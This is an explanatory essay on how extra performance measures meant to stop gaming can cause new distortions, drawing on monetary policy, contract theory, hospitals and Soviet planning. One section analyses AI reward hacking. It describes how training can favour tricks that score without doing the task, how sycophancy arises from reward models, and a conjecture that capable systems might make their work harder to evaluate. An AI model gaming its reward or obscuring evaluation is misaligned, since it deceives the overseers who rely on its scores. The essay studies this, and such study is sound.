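# How adding performance measures to stop gaming can create new distortions

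## Proxies, gaming and the decision to add a measure

Governments, employers and AI developers often reward performance by a number, because what they care about is hard to observe and the number is easy to collect. The people or AI systems being rewarded may then find ways to raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure, and a common response is to add a second number. For instance, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and makes the number of questions part of the grade. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, uses this case to illustrate a perverse incentive, because pupils now ask questions that get in the way of learning. Suppose the teacher then gives extra marks for questions that quote the textbook. The disruptive questions stop, but pupils now spend the lesson searching the book for something to quote. Whether they learn more than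 before depends on how much they learn from the search.

Economists call the party that sets the objective and the rewards the principal, and the party that acts to earn those rewards the agent. Here the teacher is the principal and the pupils are the agents. The true objective is what the principal wants but cannot fully measure (learning), and the proxy is the measurable quantity the principal rewards instead (the number of questions). Gaming means raising the proxy through actions that do not serve the true objective. When an AI system does this, researchers call it reward hacking. Distortion is the gap between how the agent spends its effort and how the principal would want it spent. It can arise without gaming. For example, a pupil might ask sincere questions all day and neglect written work, when the teacher would want effort spent on both. An added measure is any metric, bonus, penalty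 or criterion that the principal adds to the objective to correct gaming it has observed.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about proxies began as a remark about central banking. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described running it as troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. The Bank had been encouraged by research on the 1960s that found a fairly steady relationship between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. *Setting monetary objectives* (Fforde, 1982), an account by another Bank official, reports that equations built on those statistics proved useless once the 1971 banking reforms took effect. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities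 rely on it for control. In a later recollection, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he explains that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the quantities policymakers had chosen as targets, and that he had meant the line as a throwaway joke.

In that original sense, the law concerns forecasting relationships and can hold even when nobody is trying to cheat. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a more social version, probably earlier. Campbell's law says that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School tests were one of his examples. They may be good evidence of achievement under ordinary teaching, but once scores become the goal, they lose value as evidence and also distort the teaching.

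The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, and tightens a line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is about lost information. The target may still be worth having, since pupils may learn more under a test that has become a poor guide to how much they know. Campbell's second clause, about damage to the activity itself, comes closest to distortion as the term is used here. None of the three formulations establishes what happens when the principal adds another measure.

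British monetary policy was an early case of that too. In 1980 the Conservative government built its plan against inflation around one aggregate, sterling M3 (£M3), a broad count of cash and bank deposits, which it wanted to grow by 7 to 11 per cent a year. £M3 grew well above that range while inflation fell. Fforde attributes part of the overshoot to lenders who had avoided direct controls by moving business offshore or outside the banks. When the government abolished the controls in the summer of 1980, that business came back and raised the figure. The banks' entry into mortgage lending and a civil service strike raised it again in 1981. On 9 March 1982 the Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, who had argued a year earlier that no single measure could fully describe monetary conditions, told Parliament that one range of 8 to 12 per cent would now apply to three aggregates: £M3, a second broad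 measure called PSL2, and the narrow measure M1 (Hansard, 1982). *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, a memoir-history by Hotson (2010), an economist who worked at the Bank, relates that Howe's successor Nigel Lawson dropped M1 and PSL2 in 1984, when both happened to be overshooting, brought in a target for the monetary base (M0), and suspended the £M3 target in October 1985. Fforde blames structural change in finance far more than manipulation, so the episode fits Goodhart's original meaning better than it fits gaming. Still, the extra aggregates did not give the government a measure it could follow mechanically. Hotson says the range of targets and indicators let everyone concentrate on whichever they preferred.

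### Four ways a proxy can fail

"Goodhart's law" now covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. Height goes with skill at basketball, yet the tallest players are unlikely to be the very best.
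- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops doing so at extreme values. An instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit gives a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: the principal's own intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. A planner who picks a windy area and fills it with windmills may slow the wind enough to spoil the forecast.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals acts on the proxy. In a story of doubtful truth from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

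Manheim and Garrabrant describe all four failures for a single measure. They address several measures only in a footnote, where they remark that multiple metrics and restrictions follow similar dynamics. We therefore need a separate argument for what a second measure can do about each failure.

The case for one is clearest against regressional failure, where simple arithmetic shows the gain. Let a test score *M* equal true skill *G* plus an error *e*, with *G* and *e* independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. The best estimate of skill given the score is then

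E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*e*)) = *M*/2.

A candidate who scores 3 has an expected skill of 1.5, because on average half of a high score is luck. If every candidate takes a second test with a separate error of the same size, averaging the two scores halves the variance of the error. A candidate who averages 3 then has an expected skill of 3 × 1/(1 + ½) = 2, so the gap between score and expected skill shrinks from 1.5 to 1. But if both tests share the same error, such as the same examiner's prejudice, the expected skill stays at 1.5 and the second test adds no information.

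A second measure helps against extremal failure if it still works where the original breaks down, as a sturdier wind gauge would. If the principal has checked both measures only under ordinary conditions, they may well fail together. Causal failure is harder to fix by adding a measure, because each new measure brings its own causal assumption. Manheim gives the example of a college that selects on school grades and worries that it is rewarding pupils who choose easy classes. The college could also look for applicants who join study groups, but poor grades and lack of interest may be what leads pupils to join them. The added measure would then select against the quality the college wanted.

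Adversarial failure is the kind that most often prompts an added measure, and it also makes the measure's effect hardest to predict. An inspector who counts breeding pens will deter cobra breeders, at least until they hide the pens. Because the agent responds to the new measure as well as the old, a principal cannot judge the addition by how well it would have caught past gaming.

### Reinforcement learning, and what makes an AI system an agent

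Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward. It starts from a policy, the rule or model that chooses actions, and a reward, a number that scores the results. In a video game, the policy chooses moves and the reward may be points. When a developer trains a language model this way, the model is the policy, its actions are the pieces of text it produces, and the reward is a score for the finished answer. The training algorithm lets the policy act many times, compares the rewards, and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, to search for a policy that makes the expected reward E[*R*] as large as possible. Adding a measure changes *R*, typically into a sum such as *R* = *R*₁ + *wR*₂, where *R*₁ scores the main task, *R*₂ scores something else the developer wants, and the weight *w* sets how much of one is worth giving up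 for the other.

The principal–agent description requires only that the agent's behaviour shift towards whatever earns reward, which a policy in training does by construction. It assumes nothing about the system's intentions. If chance variation in the system's behaviour produces a trick that scores well without doing the task, the algorithm makes the trick more likely, just as it would make real success more likely, because the adjustment depends on the reward and not on what the developer meant by it. The behaviour can therefore drift towards the trick even if the system neither understands the developer's purpose nor wants to evade it. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection, which also involves no intentions, among the pressures that can act on a proxy.

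AI systems differ from human agents in ways that affect what an added measure can do. A nurse or factory manager has motives besides the reward, such as professional pride or fear of exposure, and some of these limit gaming even where the measure would permit it. A model in training has no such restraint unless the developer builds it in or it carries over from earlier training. The training algorithm can also try far more variations than any workforce would. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that proxy failures matter more as the proxy is optimised more powerfully, which is why they think the problem is especially serious for AI.

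### Three things a principal may add

A principal who discovers gaming can lower the stakes or drop the measure instead of adding another. Manheim also discusses keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, choosing it after the agents have acted, and diversifying across several measures. All of these have drawbacks. Secrecy makes a scheme look unfair, and a complicated scheme may motivate people less and burden those who run it. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. Adding a measure is appealing because it leaves the existing reward in place and addresses a fault that everyone has seen. Multitask contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agents who divide effort among several tasks, gives conditions under which adding a measure is worthwhile.

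Measures added to stop gaming differ in kind, as a hospital target can illustrate. English emergency departments had a target of seeing patients within four hours. In *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, the Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF) recounts what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when they looked at how hospitals met it. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere while officials were measuring performance. Some left patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure the hospital could see them within the limit. Others put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds. A health ministry trying to stop these practices would have to decide what kind of measure to add.

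It could add a measure of a neglected quality, such as the number of scheduled operations that each hospital cancels. The four-hour target did not cover scheduled operations, and hospitals took resources from them. Counting cancellations gives hospitals a reason to stop. But the count is also a proxy, which a hospital can game by scheduling fewer operations so that it cancels fewer, and work that neither measure covers now competes for resources with the work covered by each.

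A regulator could penalise the gaming itself by fining a hospital for every trolley it records as a bed. This targets the observed behaviour and requires nothing new of hospitals that behaved honestly. Its effect depends, however, on whether inspectors detect the relabelling and how well the rule describes it. A hospital may switch to a trick the rule does not mention, or keep relabelling trolleys where inspectors are unlikely to look.

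Or it could take a second reading of the same quality, by asking a sample of patients how long they waited from the moment they arrived. This checks the hospital's own record against evidence that is harder for the hospital to alter, without adding a new goal. Gordon Richardson, Governor of the Bank of England when £M3 was overshooting, reasoned this way about money. As Hotson heard it at the time, he said that if you can see frost on the ground and the thermometer reads warm, you conclude that the thermometer is broken. As the arithmetic of the two tests showed, the value of a second reading depends on how independent it is of the first. When the readings disagree, somebody has to decide which one to believe.

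One measure can serve more than one of these purposes. A limit on how long ambulances may wait outside a hospital penalises a known trick, and it is also valuable in itself, because a waiting crew cannot answer another call. One way to tell these purposes apart is to ask what the ministry would want if no hospital had ever gamed the target. It would still care about ambulance crews and cancelled operations, but it would have no reason to check how hospitals label trolleys, and little need for a patient survey if it could trust the hospitals' records.

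## When a second measure helps: results from contract theory

A ministry gains information when it surveys patients, counts cancelled operations or fines hospitals for relabelling trolleys. An early result in contract theory, which studies how to pay people whose actions the payer cannot fully observe, favours adding such measures. If an agent has only one kind of effort to give, any new evidence about that effort is worth using. The result weakens when the agent has several activities to choose from, and weakens further when some of them are gaming.

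### New information about effort

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a principal who sees an outcome but not the effort behind it. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could watch the repairman, the best contract would pay a flat wage for an effort of 1, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare would be 0.75. An owner who sees only the running time has to pay more for long runs, so the repairman's pay depends partly on luck, and he dislikes that risk. The best contract then produces an effort of only 0.5, and the weighted sum falls to 0.5625.

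A second signal can win back part of that loss. Suppose the owner also has an inspector's note on how clean the machine was. Write *x* for the running time, *y* for the note and *a* for the effort. The note is worthless only if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two parts,

*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x* | *a*),

so that effort appears only in the part that leaves out *y*. An owner who knows the running time then learns nothing more about effort from the note. A coin toss fails this test, and so does a second copy of the running time. A careless inspector's note passes it, as long as effort makes a good note somewhat more likely. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It agrees with the earlier arithmetic of the two test scores.

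*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in this literature, and extends it to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical shortcut fails. The shortcut checks only that the agent would not gain from a slightly different level of effort, and ignores large changes. But Holmstrom's repairman chooses only how hard to work, and more work is always better for the owner. He can't polish the machine for the inspector and leave the bearings dry. If he could, a good note might be evidence of polishing instead of repair.

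### Several tasks and one measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled an agent who divides his attention among several tasks. Their leading example is the debate over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or clear writing, which teachers also encourage, and time spent on the tested skills usually leaves less time for the others.

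Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that pay is a fixed sum plus a weight times the score, and asked what weight the school should choose. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the school of a little more tested and untested teaching. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how fast each kind becomes harder as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ how much harder one becomes when the teacher does more of the other. With *r* for the teacher's dislike of risk and *σ*² for the noise in the score, the best weight is

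*a*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

The multitask argument is in the numerator. An extra unit of tested teaching is worth *B*₁, but it displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of untested teaching, each worth *B*₂. With a perfectly accurate test (*σ*² = 0), *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ both 1, and *C*₁₂ at 0.5, the best weight is 0.5 if both kinds of teaching are worth 1. If the untested kind is worth 2, the best weight is 0, so the school should ignore the test in setting pay even though it is accurate. If the untested kind is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean paying teachers for low scores. Teachers could produce low scores without effort, so the lowest practical weight is 0. If each kind of teaching makes the other easier, with *C*₁₂ at −0.5, the best weight rises to 1.5 when both are worth 1.

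The formula assumes that teachers do some untested teaching without being paid for it. It also shows why weak incentives can be best even where a good measure exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered this as an explanation for why employers pay fixed wages far more often than the one-task theory predicts, which was a puzzle at the time.

The school puts little weight on test scores because it can't reward the other kind of teaching. If it found a decent measure of writing or curiosity, it could reward both kinds, and test scores would become more useful too. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw the same pattern in manufacturing, where employers who pay by the piece often monitor quality as well, because piece rates alone would lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

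Holmstrom and Milgrom also noticed that once monitoring has secured the quality of the goods, workers on piece rates may abuse shared equipment or skimp on its maintenance, so the distortion shifts from quality to equipment. A firm can sometimes avoid this problem by redesigning jobs instead of pay. They recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For instance, a school could assign basic skills and higher-order thinking to different teachers, if the two can be taught separately.

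### Congruity, noise and a worked example

A performance measure can fail because it is noisy, meaning that luck moves it, or because it has poor congruity, meaning that the actions that raise it differ from the actions the principal wants. George Baker's 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* focused on poor congruity. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, imperfect proxies lead the agent to misallocate effort, so the principal does best with weaker incentives than standard theory recommends. Feltham and Xie's 1994 paper on the congruity and diversity of performance measures considered both problems. Poor congruity directs effort to the wrong tasks and noise makes strong incentives expensive, and adding a measure can help by reducing either one.

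An invented example shows how much the effect of adding a measure depends on the kind of measure. A factory worker chooses quantity *q*, quality *k* and gaming *g*, which means logging items that do not exist. The factory values *q* + *k*. The worker's effort costs ½(*q*² + *k*² + *g*²), and there is no noise. Surplus is value minus the cost of effort. Wages do not affect surplus because they only move money from the factory to the worker. Surplus is highest when *q* = *k* = 1 and *g* = 0, where it equals 2 − 1 = 1.

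The factory first pays by the log, which records *q* + *g*. Real and false entries earn the same, so at a rate of *a* per entry, the worker sets *q* = *a* and *g* = *a* and does nothing for quality. The surplus is *a* − *a*², which peaks at 0.25 when *a* = 0.5. The factory then considers three additions.

| Measures in use | Weights | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Log and a clean quality measure (*k*) | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 |
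| Log and a penalty on gaming (*g*) | 1 and −1 | 0.5 |
| Log and a contaminated quality measure (*k* + 2*g*) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| The same pair, badly weighted | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Log, clean quality measure and penalty | 1, 1 and −1 | 1 |

The clean quality measure brings the largest gain of the three. It corrects the neglect of quality but doesn't reduce gaming. The penalty makes false entries unprofitable, so the factory can double the rate it pays per entry without getting more false ones, but quality remains at zero. Because each addition fixes a separate problem, the factory reaches the ideal surplus by using both.

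The contaminated measure could be a customer rating that rises with good work but twice as fast with fake reviews. For simplicity, the example treats false log entries and fake reviews as the same gaming. The rating's best weight is exactly zero. At a log rate of 0.5, the worker is already gaming at a level of 0.5, so each further unit of gaming reduces the surplus by about 0.5. A small weight *b* on the rating raises quality by *b*, which adds *b* to the surplus, but it also raises gaming by 2*b*, which cancels that gain. If fake reviews raised the rating only as fast as good work does, the factory should weight the log and the rating at one third each, and the surplus would rise to 0.333. If they raised it more than twice as fast, the best weight would still be zero, because the factory would gain nothing by penalizing high ratings that the worker can lower without effort.

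The rating carries information about quality that the log lacks, but it is worthless in this scheme because the worker can raise it in ways that cost as much as the extra quality is worth.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) gives congruity a geometric meaning. What each action contributes to the true objective can be drawn as an arrow, here (1, 1, 0) for quantity, quality and gaming. What each action contributes to the measure is a second arrow, here (1, 0, 1) for the log. The smaller the angle between them, the more congruent the measure. In the factory, with no noise, the best surplus from a single measure is the ideal surplus times the squared cosine of the angle. The log lies at 60 degrees to the objective, which gives 0.25. The clean quality measure lies at 45 degrees, which gives 0.5 on its own, and the contaminated rating lies at about 72 degrees, which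 gives 0.1. A factory with no log would therefore have some use for the rating, so whether a measure is worth adding depends on which measures the principal already has.

Noise does less damage than contamination here. Suppose the clean quality measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for unrelated tasks, the measure's best weight is 1/(1 + *rσ*²), and it adds half that amount to the surplus. The gain is 0.25 when *rσ*² is 1, and still 0.05 for a very noisy measure with *rσ*² at 9. By contrast, a perfectly precise measure of the wrong mixture may add nothing.

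For a single measure, though, noise and gaming can look the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best incentives are exactly what they would be with noise. The factory's log is an example, since a log with no gaming and *rσ*² = 1 would also have a best weight of 0.5 and yield 0.25. A principal who sees only that strong incentives on a measure work badly can't tell whether to look for a more precise measure or one that is harder to game.

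### How a measure that could be ignored does harm

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) state that a second signal never has negative value in a contract. A principal who finds the signal useless can give it a weight of zero and be no worse off. So when an added measure makes things worse, as in the factory's loss of 0.375 and in real cases, something must have stopped the principal from choosing zero or from knowing that it should.

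The most likely cause is a badly chosen weight. Weighting the log and the rating equally, a seemingly moderate choice, turns a surplus of 0.25 into a loss. Even a careful factory can make this kind of mistake. Suppose it believes that fake reviews raise the rating only as fast as good work does. It then sets both weights at one third, as the theory advises, and expects a surplus of 0.333. If fake reviews in fact raise the rating twice as fast, the surplus is 0.056, less than before the factory added the rating. The problem is milder in Baker's model, where the employer knows that its accounting system weights contributions to profit incorrectly and can limit the damage. As Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise it, the employer responds by weakening incentives generally.

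Sometimes the principal doesn't know that an action exists. California passed a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, and riders strapped them to their arms. Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke until it noticed one of them eating lunch with one hand and hitting the easiest key to reach with the other. *Loopholes*, a preliminary draft by Jehiel and Newman (2009), starts from these stories and models employers who are unsure what cheating is possible and learn by watching other firms.

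In one model, a new employer observes a few existing workers and then chooses between a cheap, simple contract and a costlier one that prevents cheating, either through a higher wage or through a clause that the employer pays to enforce. If the employer has seen cheating, it chooses the costlier contract. If it hasn't, cheating may be impossible, or the workers it watched may have had contracts that prevented it. Suppose a simple contract earns 0.16 where cheating is impossible and nothing where it is possible, and a protective clause costs 0.03. A contract with the clause then earns 0.13 in either case, so the employer leaves the clause out if it is more than about 81 per cent (0.13/0.16) sure that cheating is impossible.

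Contracts that prevent cheating therefore also remove the evidence that protection is needed. When most firms have closed the loophole, newcomers see honest workers, conclude that protection is a waste, and offer contracts that workers exploit. If each newcomer observes one firm, Jehiel and Newman find a steady state in which half of all contracts have the loophole. That share falls slowly as newcomers observe more firms. By the paper's formula, about one contract in six still has the loophole when each newcomer observes ten. In an extension with several ways to cheat, firms add clauses one at a time, eventually return to a simple contract, and start the cycle again. Employers in the model may also keep paying for protection against cheating that no worker could carry out.

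So Jehiel and Newman give a reason to keep a penalty that no longer catches anyone, which matters when a proxy is revised repeatedly as new gaming appears. They do not show that clauses create new ways to cheat, but *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* comes closer to showing this. It simulates how contracts evolve as lawyers reuse and combine terms from earlier ones to stop a borrower from making bad investments while allowing good ones. The abstract, as Private Law Theory reproduces it, presents loopholes as an inherent by-product of this kind of learning. It opens with the clothing company J Crew, which in 2016 used a gap in a complex debt contract to move $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. A summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) adds that interactions between defined terms may open loopholes. If that is right, a principal can't judge a new clause without reading the rest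 of the contract, just as the factory can't judge a rating without knowing how its worker already games the log.

A principal who knows that a measure should get zero weight may still be unable to convince the agent that it will. Suppose the factory displays customer ratings on a screen and announces that they do not affect pay. A worker who expects the manager to remember them at promotion time will still collect fake reviews. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes a principal who commits to a rule for setting the weights before the agent acts from one who keeps discretion until afterwards. Under discretion, the agent responds to the weights it expects, so a zero weight protects the principal only if the agent expects zero. Collecting and publishing the measure makes the agent less likely to expect that.

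The fourth cause is the loss of effort that the agent was giving without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it among tasks. Suppose a builder is happy to work eight hours a day on a house for a fixed fee, and agrees to spend five of them on careful finishing and three on keeping to the schedule. The owner then adds a bonus for completing the house on time. Even if the bonus is small, only the hours spent on the schedule earn extra money, so the builder stops doing the careful finishing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract has no bonus, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

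Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and miserable. Deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Here too, a second measure, quality, makes it safe to reward the first, timeliness. The prediction that the builder abandons careful work entirely assumes that he finds the two kinds of work exactly interchangeable. A builder who took some pride in the finishing would cut back less, as in the teaching formula. The model also omits any effect of bonuses on the builder's attitudes. If bonuses make people care less about their work, as many psychologists have argued, they do further harm that the model doesn't count.

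### Keeping the weights opaque

A principal who can't find a clean measure might hide how much each existing measure counts. Jeremy Bentham applied this idea to civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates would study everything if they could not tell what the examiners would ask. Bevan and Hood made a similar proposal for English hospitals in 2004, comparing unpredictable assessment to an unseen exam.

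Ederer and colleagues worked out when this should succeed. In their model, an agent has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. The principal wants a reasonable amount of both. If the principal announces the weights, the agent puts too much effort into his easier task. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts can't prevent this, because no set of linear contracts gets both types of agent to put effort into both tasks.

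Suppose instead that the principal commits to tossing a coin after the work is done. If it lands heads, the first task pays 0.9 per unit and the second 0.1; if it lands tails, the rates are swapped. An agent who puts ten units into the first task earns either 9 or 1, while an agent who splits them evenly earns 5 either way. The average is 5 in both cases, so an agent who dislikes risk will shift some effort from the task he finds easier to the other one to make his pay more certain, and he will split his effort more evenly when the two rates are further apart.

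The coin adds risk, for which the principal must compensate the agent. Ederer and colleagues show that some announced contract always does better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he is too tolerant of risk to work on both tasks, or if the principal has little need for balance. The coin does better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. In such cases, the principal can earn nearly as much as if it knew the agent's type.

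The benefit of randomising the weights comes from the agent's dislike of risk, which some agents lack. A reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises expected reward responds to a coin toss between two sets of weights roughly as it would to their average, so a developer who drops scoring criteria at random during training would need some other reason to expect balanced effort across them. Even with people who dislike risk, randomising the weights does not deter an action that dishonestly raises both measures, because either set of weights rewards it.

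### Applying the theory to AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026) applied the 1991 model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that reward hacking is a structural consequence of limited evaluation, and that patching one instance at a time cannot remove it.

They assume that the quality of an answer has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They also assume that the system responds to the evaluation and has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions. A number *λ* between 0 and 1, which they call the alignment gap, describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to an objective it has internalised. If the principal gives dimension *i* a true weight *w*ᵢ and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*ᵢ, the system behaves as if the weight were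 *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ. If the evaluation misses a dimension, that weight is only (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ.

Dividing the effective weight by the true one gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index,

*D*ᵢ = *λr*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*),

with the *r* term missing for unevaluated dimensions, which therefore share the lowest value. They explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in this way. If human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will give satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and satisfaction will have the higher index. The practical attraction is that a developer can compute *r*ᵢ from a reward model before deployment, which an employer can rarely do with a human pay scheme. The true weights still have to come from experts or surveys.

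Their main proposition follows from the index. Unevaluated dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective to true weight, so the system gives them too little effort, and total value falls short of the ideal. The proof holds for any incomplete evaluation that covers at least one dimension. But it compares the result with an ideal, while a principal considering another measure needs a comparison with the evaluation already in place.

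Another invented example shows that the two comparisons can give different results. A system divides an effort budget of 1 among three qualities with true weights 1, 1 and 2. Effort *e* on a quality produces √*e* of it. The system applies the true weight to measured qualities and half the true weight to unmeasured ones, which is Wang and Huang's model with *λ* = 0.5 and *r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ. Because of the square-root returns, the effort on each quality is proportional to the square of the weight the system applies to it.

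| Qualities measured | Shares of effort | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44, 0.11, 0.44 | 2.333 |
| First and second | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.309 |
| First and third | 0.19, 0.05, 0.76 | 2.400 |
| All three, or none | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 2.449 |

Measuring the second quality as well as the first lowers the value, because the extra effort comes partly from the third quality, which matters most and was already getting too little effort. Measuring the third instead of the second raises the value. If all three qualities have a true weight of 1, measuring the second as well as the first raises the value from 1.633 to 1.667. The proposition is correct in all these cases, and some distortion remains whenever coverage is partial. An added measure can still help or harm, depending on whether it draws effort from something that was already neglected and worth more.

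Oddly, the result in the table's last row is ideal even with no measures at all, because the system halves every weight and so keeps the proportions right. The model's budget is fixed, so measurement can redirect effort but never increase it. The factory worker, by contrast, does nothing useful until someone pays him. Wang and Huang's model therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of measurement, which is increasing total effort.

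The example also contradicts their claim that a measured dimension receives too much effort only when *D*ᵢ is above 1. When only the first quality is measured, its index is exactly 1, yet it receives 0.44 of the budget against an ideal of 0.17. An index of 1 is high if the others are at 0.5. The index is therefore more useful for ranking dimensions by how far they depart from their ideal effort than as a test with a fixed threshold.

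Wang and Huang argue that evaluation can cover a shrinking share of an AI system's quality dimensions as the system gains tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since one tool's output may be a bad input for the other. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and a hundred create at least 5,050. With two checks per tool, coverage drops from 20 in 55, or 36 per cent, to 200 in 5,050, or 4 per cent. In general, coverage shrinks towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider this the normal case, because connecting a new tool takes about the same effort each time, while testing it against all the earlier ones takes more and more.

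The assumptions imply that coverage declines, but not that harm grows. Wang and Huang infer the growth in harm from the claim that distortion always rises as coverage falls. They attribute this claim to their main proposition, but the proposition doesn't establish it and the three-quality example contradicts it. If every dimension is equally valuable, and the tool numbers and half weights stay the same, the system with ten tools loses 5.7 per cent of the ideal value and the one with a hundred loses 1.7 per cent. When the evaluation misses nearly everything, nearly all the weights shrink by the same factor, so their proportions are almost right. The pessimistic conclusion could still hold if the few evaluated dimensions carry very large rewards, or if the unevaluated ones include serious harms. Either may well be true of real systems, but it needs its own evidence.

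A developer might try to avoid the counting problem with a single judgement of the whole task. A single score would cause no distortion if it weighted every dimension correctly, but such a score is hard to produce, and a judge who looks at the whole task may overlook the same interactions that a list of checks would. Wang and Huang object that one score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. This is not convincing, because the reward in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum over the evaluated dimensions. Wang and Huang concede that dimensions often move together, so that careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. Effort aimed at an evaluated quality may then also improve an unevaluated one, which reduces the distortion without removing it.

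They also conjecture, without claiming a proof, that a sufficiently capable system will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The number of effective measures would then depend on the system as well as the developer, and adding measures could be self-defeating.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining reward models, already includes a distortion index based on Wang and Huang's idea, with a different formula. It scores how well a set of test cases covers each quality. A quality's distortion is one minus its coverage relative to that of the best-covered quality. A high number therefore marks neglect, the reverse of the original index. For systems with tools, the library multiplies distortion by a rule-of-thumb factor and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so every quality with a starting distortion above roughly 0.15 reaches the cap, and a developer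 can no longer use the index to decide which of them to measure first.

Wang and Huang propose testing their claim about tools by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and tracking its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores, but they report no results. To learn what an added measure does, an experimenter would have to hold the tools fixed, add evaluated dimensions one at a time, and check after each addition how quality changed on the other dimensions.

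## Soviet factories and the growing list of plan targets

Soviet planners spent decades adding, dropping and restoring performance measures, but they never changed just one while holding everything else fixed. The principal was the state, acting through the industrial ministries and Gosplan, the state planning committee. The agent was the enterprise, typically a factory, whose managers earned bonuses for fulfilling an annual plan. Economists call the targets used to judge managers success indicators, as in the title of Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). According to *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, the bonus for meeting the output target was 40 to 60 per cent of a manager's monthly salary, and beating the target brought more. A manager who fell short got no bonus, according to Grigoriadis's lecture notes on central planning. Missing the target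 by 1 per cent could therefore cost a manager about half a month's salary, while beating it by 1 per cent brought only a little extra.

### Gross output

Before 1965, the main monetary measure was the gross value of output, the total price of everything a factory had made, including unfinished goods. This total let planners combine lathes and presses, which have no useful physical unit in common. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, gives another reason for the stress on quantity. The central authorities planned in physical amounts and made the ministries responsible for delivering them, so the ministries needed managers who put quantity first.

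Much of the evidence on what managers did comes from Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* (1982). He worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before emigrating, and he relies partly on his own observations. He reports that managers understated their unfinished goods when they drew up the plan and overstated them when they reported results. A factory could then meet its target while finishing too few products.

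Gross output targets also rewarded factories for using costly materials. Suppose two machines each take 20 roubles' worth of work, but one contains 40 roubles of metal and the other 80. The first adds 60 roubles to the factory's gross output and the second adds 100, even if customers would be just as happy with the cheaper one.

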